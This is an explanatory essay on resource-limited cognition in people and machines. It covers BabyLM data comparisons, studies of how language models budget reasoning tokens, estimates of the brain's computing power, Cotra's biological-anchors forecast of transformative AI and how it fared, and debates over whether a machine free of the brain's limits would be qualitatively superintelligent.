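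Lieder and Griffiths replied that the mind has several kinds of limit. A cap on how much someone can store is different from a cap on how much they can do with it. They also said that researchers must either base an assumed limit on evidence or test it afterwards, and should judge a model by whether it predicts findings other than the ones used to fit it. The example allows such a test. Someone who recalls exactly three visits for a prize of 100 points must have a cost between about 2.6 and 4.2 points. If the prize doubles and the cost stays the same, that person should recall at least five, and the model is wrong if they still recall three.

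This is a good answer in principle, but such tests are hard to carry out. Cvetomir Dimov, another commentator, said that even simple behaviour involves many mental processes at once, so an experiment rarely isolates the limit of any one of them. Lieder and Griffiths agree that this can make their models hard to refute in practice. Still, some tests have found that people behave less than optimally. When participants earn points for correctly judging which way dots are moving, researchers can calculate when the participants should stop looking. Participants tend to gather evidence beyond that point, although psychologists have more often criticised people for thinking too little.

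Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that people make foolish trade-offs all the time. They drive drunk, die taking selfies and forget to pull the ripcord when parachuting. People also recognise hundreds of faces from school but can't remember a ten-digit passport number, and Davis and Marcus saw nothing in the theory to explain the difference. Lieder and Griffiths replied that a procedure can be best on average and still fail in particular cases, and that human memory may suit the environment in which it evolved, where faces mattered and passport numbers didn't exist. The point about averages is correct. The appeal to an ancestral environment is riskier, because researchers can adjust their assumptions about that environment after seeing the results, and nobody can measure it.

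Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised a different objection, that saving effort can explain why someone responds too weakly to evidence, but not why they would respond in the wrong direction. In one experiment, participants lifted a 250-gram box, then lifted it together with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that the one box felt heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths showed that a simple model can produce this illusion by assuming that people estimate weight from uncertain impressions of volume and density. But that model doesn't account for the effort of thinking, so if it is right, it makes the illusion look more reasonable without showing that limited resources cause it.

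Lieder and Griffiths say they never meant to prove that people are rational. They assume that people make the best use of their resources to narrow down the possible explanations, and then test what follows. That is enough to defend a research method, but the argument from the three limits needs more. The limits can explain why human intelligence has its form only if evolution or learning has at least roughly fitted the mind to them.

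AI systems that try to work out what people want will get it wrong if they misjudge people's limits. In *Humans*, Griffiths imagines a superintelligent system watching people who have never cured cancer. The system would be wrong to conclude that they don't care about a cure, since they may be unable to find one. It needs a model of people's limits to tell a lack of interest from a lack of ability.

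### A child's words and a model's words

The contrast between humans and AI systems is easiest to quantify in the amount of data they learn from. Griffiths reports that GPT-3, the most successful language model when he was writing, was trained on over 400 billion tokens. Someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that many words. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

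That paper examines the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that researchers started in 2023 to test how well models learn from a developmentally realistic number of words. One track allows fewer than 100 million words and another fewer than 10 million. At 150 words a minute, 100 million words would take about fifteen months of continuous speech. Over twelve years of childhood, that is about 23,000 words a day. A model trained on one trillion words gets ten thousand times as many as the 100 million limit.

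A model can learn a good deal from small amounts of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reported that, on the competition's own tests, the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Those tests cover grammar and language understanding, which are only part of what people use language models for. A model also needs text to learn facts about law, chemistry and programming, and no child learns all of these from conversation. So the ten-thousandfold gap overstates how much more text a model needs to learn the language itself.

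The training texts also differ from what a child hears. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first competition's text was developmentally plausible, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. But children have the advantage of being able to see what people are talking about, ask questions and get answers. BabyLM shows that a machine can learn much of a language's grammar from roughly as many words as a child might hear, but not that it learns the way a child does. The result fits the view that developers use large training sets partly by choice, because obtaining text is cheaper for them than designing a better learner.

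A common reply is that the comparison counts the wrong data. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a newborn's brain, while a language model starts from random parameters. Griffiths himself suggests treating evolution as the brain's "pre-training", the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. On this view, humans get their inductive bias from evolution and their data from childhood, while a machine gets both in a single step.

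Machine-learning researchers can separate the two steps with *metalearning*, or learning to learn. In one popular method, a network starts with parameters $\theta$ and adjusts them a little for each task $t$:

$\phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_t(\theta)$

Here $L_t$ is the network's error on the task, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L_t$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. This inner loop corresponds to learning within a lifetime. An outer loop then searches for the starting point $\theta$ that minimizes the total error after adjustment, $\sum_t L_t(\phi_t)$. This outer loop corresponds to evolution, because it produces a learner that needs little data for each new task.

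The analogy between evolution and pre-training may explain a child's head start, but it doesn't close the gap in data. Evolution involved no training on English, and the genome that carries its results is very small compared with a modern model's parameters. Evolution could have given children a strong tendency to learn languages, but not the words of one. If pre-training corresponds to evolution, childhood should be compared with what the model learns afterwards. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, showed that a pre-trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its context window. Fast learning is therefore less distinctively human than the raw data totals suggest, though a child becomes a fast learner after far fewer words.

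### When machines have to economise

Most machines don't have all three human limits, because engineers can usually give them more data, computing power or communication. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which might have all three. It has to act on its own with little power, and its messages home are slow and carry little information. He expects such a machine to resemble people more than most machines do.

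Ordinary language models show one effect of limited computation. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines Jev, a model that picks one of several given options in a single pass, without writing anything out first. Jev found and selected records without error among up to 64 options, but its accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 per cent when the answer depended on sixteen successive updates to one user's record. On realistic decisions, it correctly answered 97.5 per cent of the questions that a reference language model could solve in one pass, but only 74 per cent of those for which the reference model had to write out intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the errors on updates to interference between similar records, so limited computation may not be the only cause. Still, a model that can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass benefits from splitting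 a problem into steps, as a person does.

This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*, and every token takes time and electricity, so developers want models to reason for longer only when it helps. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces this problem back to bounded optimality and other AI research of the 1990s. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking, in which a model reasons for longer than the problem is worth, as a failure of resource-rational control. As in the restaurant example, a model should continue only if the expected benefit of more thought outweighs the time and electricity it would use.

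Current models can be poor at dividing effort among several problems that share one budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model was shown the points for every question and had a single limit on its total reasoning tokens. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, rather than starting, as a sensible candidate would, with those that offered many points for little work. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort spent on it was −0.48, so later questions tended to get less. The correlation between points and effort was only 0.11.

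As the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions that the five locally run models seriously attempted fell from 80 to 40 per cent. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, one of two newer models in the study, reached only 23 per cent of the questions in the longest exams. When told to plan ahead, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the valuable questions. Fan and colleagues tested no people and none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the results don't show how far the best systems fall short of a human candidate.

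These models worked under a tight limit but lacked the skill that such a limit makes useful. This is compatible with the argument from human limits, whose easily overlooked premise is that a limit shapes a mind only if something, such as evolution or training, rewards the mind for coping with it. Developers have usually tested models on one question at a time, so saving effort for the next one has no benefit.

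Researchers are now trying to give AI systems the missing ability to decide how to use limited computation. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, teach a model to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and whether to attempt it, then reward it for spreading a fixed budget over several problems. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives an agent an explicit component for choosing what to work on next. On four benchmarks with three leading models, this agent beat direct control in every comparison at the main budget settings. Part of the improvement came from using tokens that the simpler agents left unused.

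## Counting the brain's computation to forecast what machines can do

Engineers who limit a model to a fixed number of tokens know how much computation they have allowed it. Nobody knows the brain's computing power that exactly, but forecasters have tried to estimate it. They reason that the brain is the only known system that can do everything people do, so a computer with as much computing power might do the same if it had the right program. They usually state their estimates in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

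### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than thirty experts and tried four ways of estimating a rate of computation that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares this to counting the bricks in the only bridge that exists. If it has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge, but a better builder might need far fewer.

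Carlsmith put most weight on modelling the brain's mechanism. He reasoned that a process inside a cell affects what a person can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model needs to reproduce the signals and can leave out much of the rest. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and he thought that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. He allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike that arrives at a synapse. With values from the middle of each range,

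$(3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{synapses}) \times (0.3\ \text{spikes per second}) \times (10\ \text{FLOP per spike}) \approx 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}$

The lowest values give 10^13 FLOP/s and the highest give 10^17. He got the same range by allowing between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. The upper figure would be enough to run a version of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every neuron, a level of detail he expected many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

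The range depends on two uncertain assumptions. Carlsmith assumed that it already covers the computation the brain needs for learning, which he called a significant source of uncertainty. He also assumed that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, would add comparatively little. Most of the experts with an opinion agreed about those signals, but he warned that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

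Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who made some of the best-known early forecasts of this kind, estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output more fully need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith was unsure about these network figures, partly because nobody has shown that a machine needs such large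 networks to do the retina's job.

Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, so processing ten pictures a second, roughly a person's pace, takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. He guessed that fully matching human recognition would take a hundred times more, and that recognition occupies about 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain. Those guesses give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called the guesses "very made-up".

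The physical limit on energy provides a rough ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is

$(1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules per bit}$

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives about 7 × 10^21 erased bits per second. An ideal computer running on the same power could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit. The limit would be about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits, and about 10^19 FLOP/s with the multiplication circuits that chips now use.

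This limit applies to ordinary computer arithmetic, and the brain may not work that way. In theory, a system can carry out long computations while erasing very few bits, so Landauer's principle alone does not rule out a brain whose work would take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match. Carlsmith thought such a brain unlikely, mainly because several experts were confident that real neurons use far more energy per useful operation than the minimum.

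The last method estimates the brain's computation from its internal communication. A processor is wasted if data can't reach it fast enough, so the traffic a system can carry gives some indication of how much it computes. Carlsmith did not check the two estimates that follow. AI Impacts, a research group, counted each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a network and got between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step, which suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared the brain's internal traffic with that of a single V100, a graphics chip used for AI, which suggested 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

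Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. In 2020, ten V100 GPUs, at about $10,000 each, could reach 10^15 FLOP/s. If he was right, the arithmetic for a human-level machine was already affordable then, but nobody had the program. The hardware also needs enough memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synapse strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

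### An estimate a million times higher

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had arrived at a much larger number. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, followed a signal through a neuron step by step and compared each step with the layers of an image-recognition network. His estimate for the whole brain was about 10^21 FLOP/s, and he concluded from it and from trends in computer hardware that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. The calculation was

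$(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \times 200 \times 10{,}000 \times 5 \times (5 \times 50) \times 5 \approx 10^{21}$

The first three factors are the number of neurons, the number of time steps per second and the number of synapses on each neuron. The 5 × 50 is the number of branches on a neuron's dendrites, the tree-like fibres that receive its inputs. The other two fives allow for the lingering effects of the last five time steps, one for the synapses and one for the branches.

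Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021) that multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every possible pair, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could process the 10,000 synapses, add up their effects on each of the 250 branches, and pass on the totals. This takes about 10,000 operations instead of 2.5 million, roughly 250 times fewer. The program could also keep a running record of each neuron's state instead of revisiting every combination of the last five time steps, which reduces the work by up to another factor of 25. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, which saves about another factor of ten. Multiplied together, the three savings reduce the work by a factor of about 60,000, close to the 50,000 that Byrnes gives.

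Dividing 10^21 by 50,000 gives 2 × 10^16, which is within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his estimate, since he was only arguing that Dettmers's figure was too high. In a note added in December 2025, he wrote that he was more confident than ever in this part of his argument.

Dettmers considered 10^21 an underestimate, because neurons also compute with proteins and by switching genes on and off. Byrnes replied that a complicated mechanism may do a simple job. Neuroscientists have struggled to explain the tangled circuits that produce rhythms in animals, for example, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code containing a sine function. Byrnes admitted that this was an intuition, not a rigorous argument. Still, Dettmers has the harder case to make, because the computation needed to imitate neurons only shows how much would be enough. To show that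 human-level machines are out of reach, he would have to prove that no other method needs less.

### From operations per second to dates

Moravec forecast that human-level machines would arrive at roughly the time when computers matched the brain's speed. His forecast left out the computation needed to train them. ResNet-152, another image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, centred her forecast on training computation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

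Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She had no direct evidence, so she used six *biological anchors*, quantities estimated from brains or evolution. The simplest is the computation in one human lifetime. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. She raised this to 10^27 because models already needed far more data than a person does and human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She raised the median again, to about 10^28, after ruling out amounts so small that some company would already have trained a transformative model.

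Three anchors combine the brain's speed with the way training costs grow in artificial networks. Cotra used the formula

$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$

where $F$ is the computation the model performs in one *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. $P$ is its number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ estimates how many training examples that many parameters require. $H$ is the *effective horizon length*, or how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For example, she considered a model that learns new video games as fast as a person, and assumed a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. With her values of 1,700 for $K$ and 0.8 for $\alpha$, the cost is

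$10^{11} \times 3600 \times 1700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$

or about $200 million at the prices she assumed. For a transformative model she used 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She did not know the right horizon and thought that anything from a second to several years was plausible. Learning the next word of a sentence gives feedback almost at once, but evolution had to wait about a generation to find out whether an animal learned well.

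Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single forecast. The weights below come from a guide to her method by the research organisation Epoch AI. She reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
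| Short horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

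Cotra's evolution anchor puts the total computation done by animals since neurons appeared at 10^41 FLOP. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds. Some later accounts give her total as 10^45, which is ten thousand times too high. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, also cite her figure as 10^41, but they argue from the sunlight reaching the Earth that the true total was at most 2 × 10^40.

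To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected how much computation a developer could afford each year. According to Epoch AI's guide, her main assumptions were that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the largest country's economy. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, with about an 8 per cent chance that it arrives before 2030 and a 78 per cent chance before 2100.

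### Whether machines must spend computation as brains do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He argued that a machine will use computation differently from a brain, so the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount a machine needs. Similarly, he argued, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

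He expected the forecast to be too late. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the debate, he placed the computation actually needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its data. New AI methods should move the requirement away from evolution and towards childhood. He also expected researchers to find better methods before the 2050s if the current ones were going to take that long.

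In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still defended using the anchors to set limits on AI timelines. For example, training a model should be more efficient than natural selection, so a developer who could afford the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP would probably have more than enough computation. But Karnofsky noted in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a developer also needs a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the right tasks, which computation doesn't provide.

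Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence are compatible, because an anchor can be a reasonable upper limit and still be a poor best guess. Cotra gets her median date by averaging the anchors, which works only if they are best guesses. If they are only upper limits, the forecast supports "probably by this date" but gives little reason to expect a long wait.

### How the forecast fared

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly because companies built enormous data centres, but finds her date about twenty years too late, judged by current opinion. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Cotra's forecast and to Tom Davidson's 2023 successor forecast with Epoch AI's data.

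Crox looked at *effective computation*, the amount of computation in the largest training runs multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Computation alone happened to grow by the same factor they had assumed for the total, 3.6 a year. Algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, while the forecasters had assumed 1.3 times. Algorithms therefore account for most of the error, though not for most of the growth.

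By a rough calculation, the assumed growth rate can shift the forecast by about ten years. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used about 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was about 3 × 10^11 times higher. Closing that gap would take about 21 years at 3.6 times a year, until 2041, or about 11 years at 10.7 times a year, until 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041, partly because she expected growth to slow.

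Cotra based her assumption about how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and said she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other input. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

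Cotra's forecast moved from the 2050s to 2030 in two steps, although people sometimes describe this as a single correction. Davidson first added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch AI's new numbers into Davidson's model, which gave a date of 2030.

Alexander regards the history as encouraging for forecasters, since fixing one or two inputs makes the model's forecast look accurate. Critics replied that this doesn't vindicate the method, partly because averaging several guesses improves a forecast only if the process that produces them tracks reality. They point to the evolution anchor, which is mostly a count of worms that have no obvious connection with how people became intelligent. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the forecast date. This makes the average robust,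 but it doesn't show that the middle anchors are right.

The critics also deny that AI improved in the way Cotra's model describes. Much of the recent progress came from letting AI systems write a long chain of thought before answering, which takes more computation when they run. GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4, though its developers probably used at most about ten times as much computation to train it, whereas earlier generations had differed by a factor of about a hundred. Cotra's model counts only training computation, so the shift to longer reasoning looks like the kind of change Yudkowsky had said it would miss. Alexander acknowledges the shift but thinks it too small to explain an error on this scale. Other defenders add that the gain was one-off, because long reasoning on every question soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

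Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so neither side can check the forecast against the event itself. The rerun date of 2030 agrees with what many people now expect, but those expectations could be wrong too. Researchers have observed the growth in computation and efficiency, which shows that Cotra's spending and price assumptions held up fairly well and her assumption about algorithms did not. No measurement so far shows whether 3 × 10^34 FLOP was a good estimate of the computation needed.

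Alexander tries to test the horizons by noting that AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He infers that the short-horizon anchor was too low. But Cotra's effective horizon measures how long it takes to get useful feedback in training, not the length of the tasks a model can complete. She expected some models trained with quick feedback to learn to handle much longer tasks, so success on those tasks doesn't show which horizon their training required.

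### A lifetime of computation, already exceeded

Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure is easier to check against real systems. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times as much, to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times as much, to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Neither model could do everything an adult can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to produce a human-level machine with the training methods of the time.

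This is weak evidence about larger amounts of computation. Grok 4's total is only half of 10^27 FLOP, the figure Cotra reached by multiplying the lifetime total by a thousand, and a twentieth of her final median for that anchor. The comparison also depends on how much computation the brain does, which is uncertain. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 clearly exceeds that range, but GPT-4 doesn't. Dettmers's figure would give a lifetime total of 10^30 FLOP, far more than either model's.

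It also doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little to *run* a human-level machine. The brain learns more from each operation, and from each word it hears, than current AI models do, and some of this advantage may come from evolution. A better training method might produce a much more capable model that runs on the same hardware.

### Energy in training and in use

Training a large AI model can take far more energy than a brain uses over decades. At 20 watts, a brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in a billion seconds, or about 5.6 megawatt-hours. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Even if such chips had run at full speed throughout, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4 would have taken about 1.4 × 10^13 joules, some 700 times the brain's total.

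Whether chips use less energy than the brain when running depends on how much computation the brain does. An H100 matches Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's speed and draws 35 times the power. But if the brain does the equivalent of only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chip is nearly three times as efficient as the brain, and if it does 10^17, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip. Until neuroscientists narrow this range, nobody can say whether chips use more energy per operation than the brain, or how much more.

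Comparing the energy used for the same piece of work is more informative. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. It performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. An H100 running at its full rated speed would use about 140 joules to produce it. A person who types one word a second needs 750 seconds, and the brain uses 15,000 joules in that time. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed, and memory and cooling also take power, but at a tenth of the ideal efficiency the model would still use only about 1,400 joules.

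The model loses this advantage when it reasons at length. If it writes 10,000 tokens of chain of thought before the answer, it uses about 15,000 joules at that lower efficiency, the same as the brain. A larger model or a longer chain would use more than the person. Training a machine can therefore take hundreds of times more energy than training a brain, while running it on short tasks takes less, so anyone who forecasts where machines will replace people has to estimate training and running energy separately.

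## Whether a machine without the brain's limits would be more than a faster human

Forecasters count the brain's operations to guess when machines will catch up with people. How far machines could go after that is a separate question, and AI safety researchers often answer it with an argument from the brain's limits:

1. Slow neurons, a small skull, a short life and narrow communication hold human thinking back.
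2. A machine can escape each of these limits.
3. A mind that escapes them can do much more than a person can.

Hardly anyone disputes that people have these limits, and Griffiths used three similar ones to explain why human intelligence takes the form it does. Engineers have already built machines without some of these limits. The dispute is mainly about the last step, because "much more" could mean doing the same work faster or doing work that no person could ever do.

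Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such a machine to be more than a faster human. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a strong version of the argument: physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, perhaps billions, and that never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. It adds that a machine far ahead in only one or two of these respects might still gain a decisive advantage.

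### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of surpassing human intelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, defines each in a short entry. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A mind ten thousand times faster than ours would finish four years of doctoral research in about three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

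The example of chimpanzees helps distinguish quality from the other two. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees given one year each.

Speed helps with any thinking task, but adding more minds helps only with some. As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* point out, a group has to be able to split its task into parts that can be done at the same time, and it generally needs more communication. Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so distinguishing them does little to show which is most dangerous. The distinction is more useful for working out where a particular success came from.

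### What the hardware figures measure

Bostrom listed ten advantages to support the claim that machines can escape the brain's limits, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. He inferred that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence, and that the brain must therefore do most of its work in parallel, as von Neumann had also concluded.

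Signals also travel slowly in the brain. Suppose a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres per second, the parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart. At the speed of light they can be 1,500 kilometres apart, and Bostrom compared a machine of roughly that size to a dwarf planet. But the human brain is much smaller than 60 centimetres across, so the skull and the brain's need for energy limit its size more than signal speed does. Size alone is also a poor guide to ability, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as ours.

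The ratio of ten million compares the speeds of parts, so it is a bad estimate of how much faster a machine would think. In one clock cycle a chip performs one small step of a calculation, and a thought may need a great many steps. Suppose a chip with a 2 GHz clock runs a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words. Each token takes 20 million cycles. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words a second, so the machine is 30 times as fast. If its developers doubled the size of the model, it might write at half the speed on the same chip.

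Counting the steps that have to happen in sequence gives a similar answer. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers, one after another. A model of that depth writing 100 tokens a second gets through 9,600 layers a second, roughly 50 to 100 times the one or two hundred steps a second that a brain can manage on Bostrom's figures. This ratio doesn't measure thinking speed either, because the model may need a long chain of thought to reach an answer that a person sees at once, or the other way round. Finding out how much faster a machine thinks requires timing it and a person on the same task and checking that they did it equally well.

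### Copies that share what they learn

Bostrom's list also includes copying. A billion copies of a program could synchronise every hour, so that each had the information gathered by all the others, whereas a child is born without its parents' knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes this ability to share knowledge central to his argument that digital intelligence may be superior to ours.

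Hinton calls what brains do *mortal computation*. The strengths of a brain's synapses suit the particular neurons they connect, and no two brains have the same neurons. Even a complete record of one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another brain, so the knowledge dies with the brain. Digital chips of the same type follow instructions identically, so an AI model's parameters work on any of them, and the knowledge lasts as long as someone keeps the file.

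The same property lets copies learn from each other. If a thousand copies of a network each read a different text, each can work out how its parameters should change, and then all of them can apply the average of those changes. Every copy has then learned something from a thousand texts after reading only one. People have to talk or write instead, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while two networks with a trillion parameters can exchange something like a trillion numbers.

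Those figures exaggerate the difference. An update to the parameters can't contain more information about the world than the text it came from. If a word carries about ten bits, a copy that reads a million words takes in at most ten million bits, or 100,000 of Hinton's sentences, however many numbers it then sends to the others. Sharing updates still saves far more reading time than a school or university can, because a thousand copies can get through a billion words while each reads only a million.

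Hinton's argument fits training well, since developers train large models on many chips that pool their changes. It fits deployed models less well, because most language models keep their parameters fixed while people use them. When one copy discovers something on a job, the discovery stays in its context window, and other copies learn about it only if that copy writes it down for them, as a person would.

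### Whether anything lies beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a machine could be qualitatively smarter than people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the fact that a universal computer, like Richards and Lillicrap's person with pencil and paper, can run any program given enough time and memory. If understanding is a kind of computation, then a person with enough time and memory could have any thought a machine could have, and people can use computers to get more of both. A machine could therefore think faster and remember more than a person, but the gap between it and us could not be like the gap between us and chimpanzees. Deutsch thinks that believing in truths only higher minds can grasp is much like believing in the supernatural.

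One reply is that people are universal but that this is not much comfort. Someone could run a chess program by hand and play its moves. If the program needs a billion steps per move and the person does one step a second, the first move takes 32 years. In Deutsch's terms the computer's only advantage is speed, yet it wins games that the person would never finish. The person also wouldn't understand the moves, because people can follow instructions without seeing why they work. In Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded optimality, what a mind achieves in limited time depends on which program it runs, and universality is no evidence that ours is a good one.

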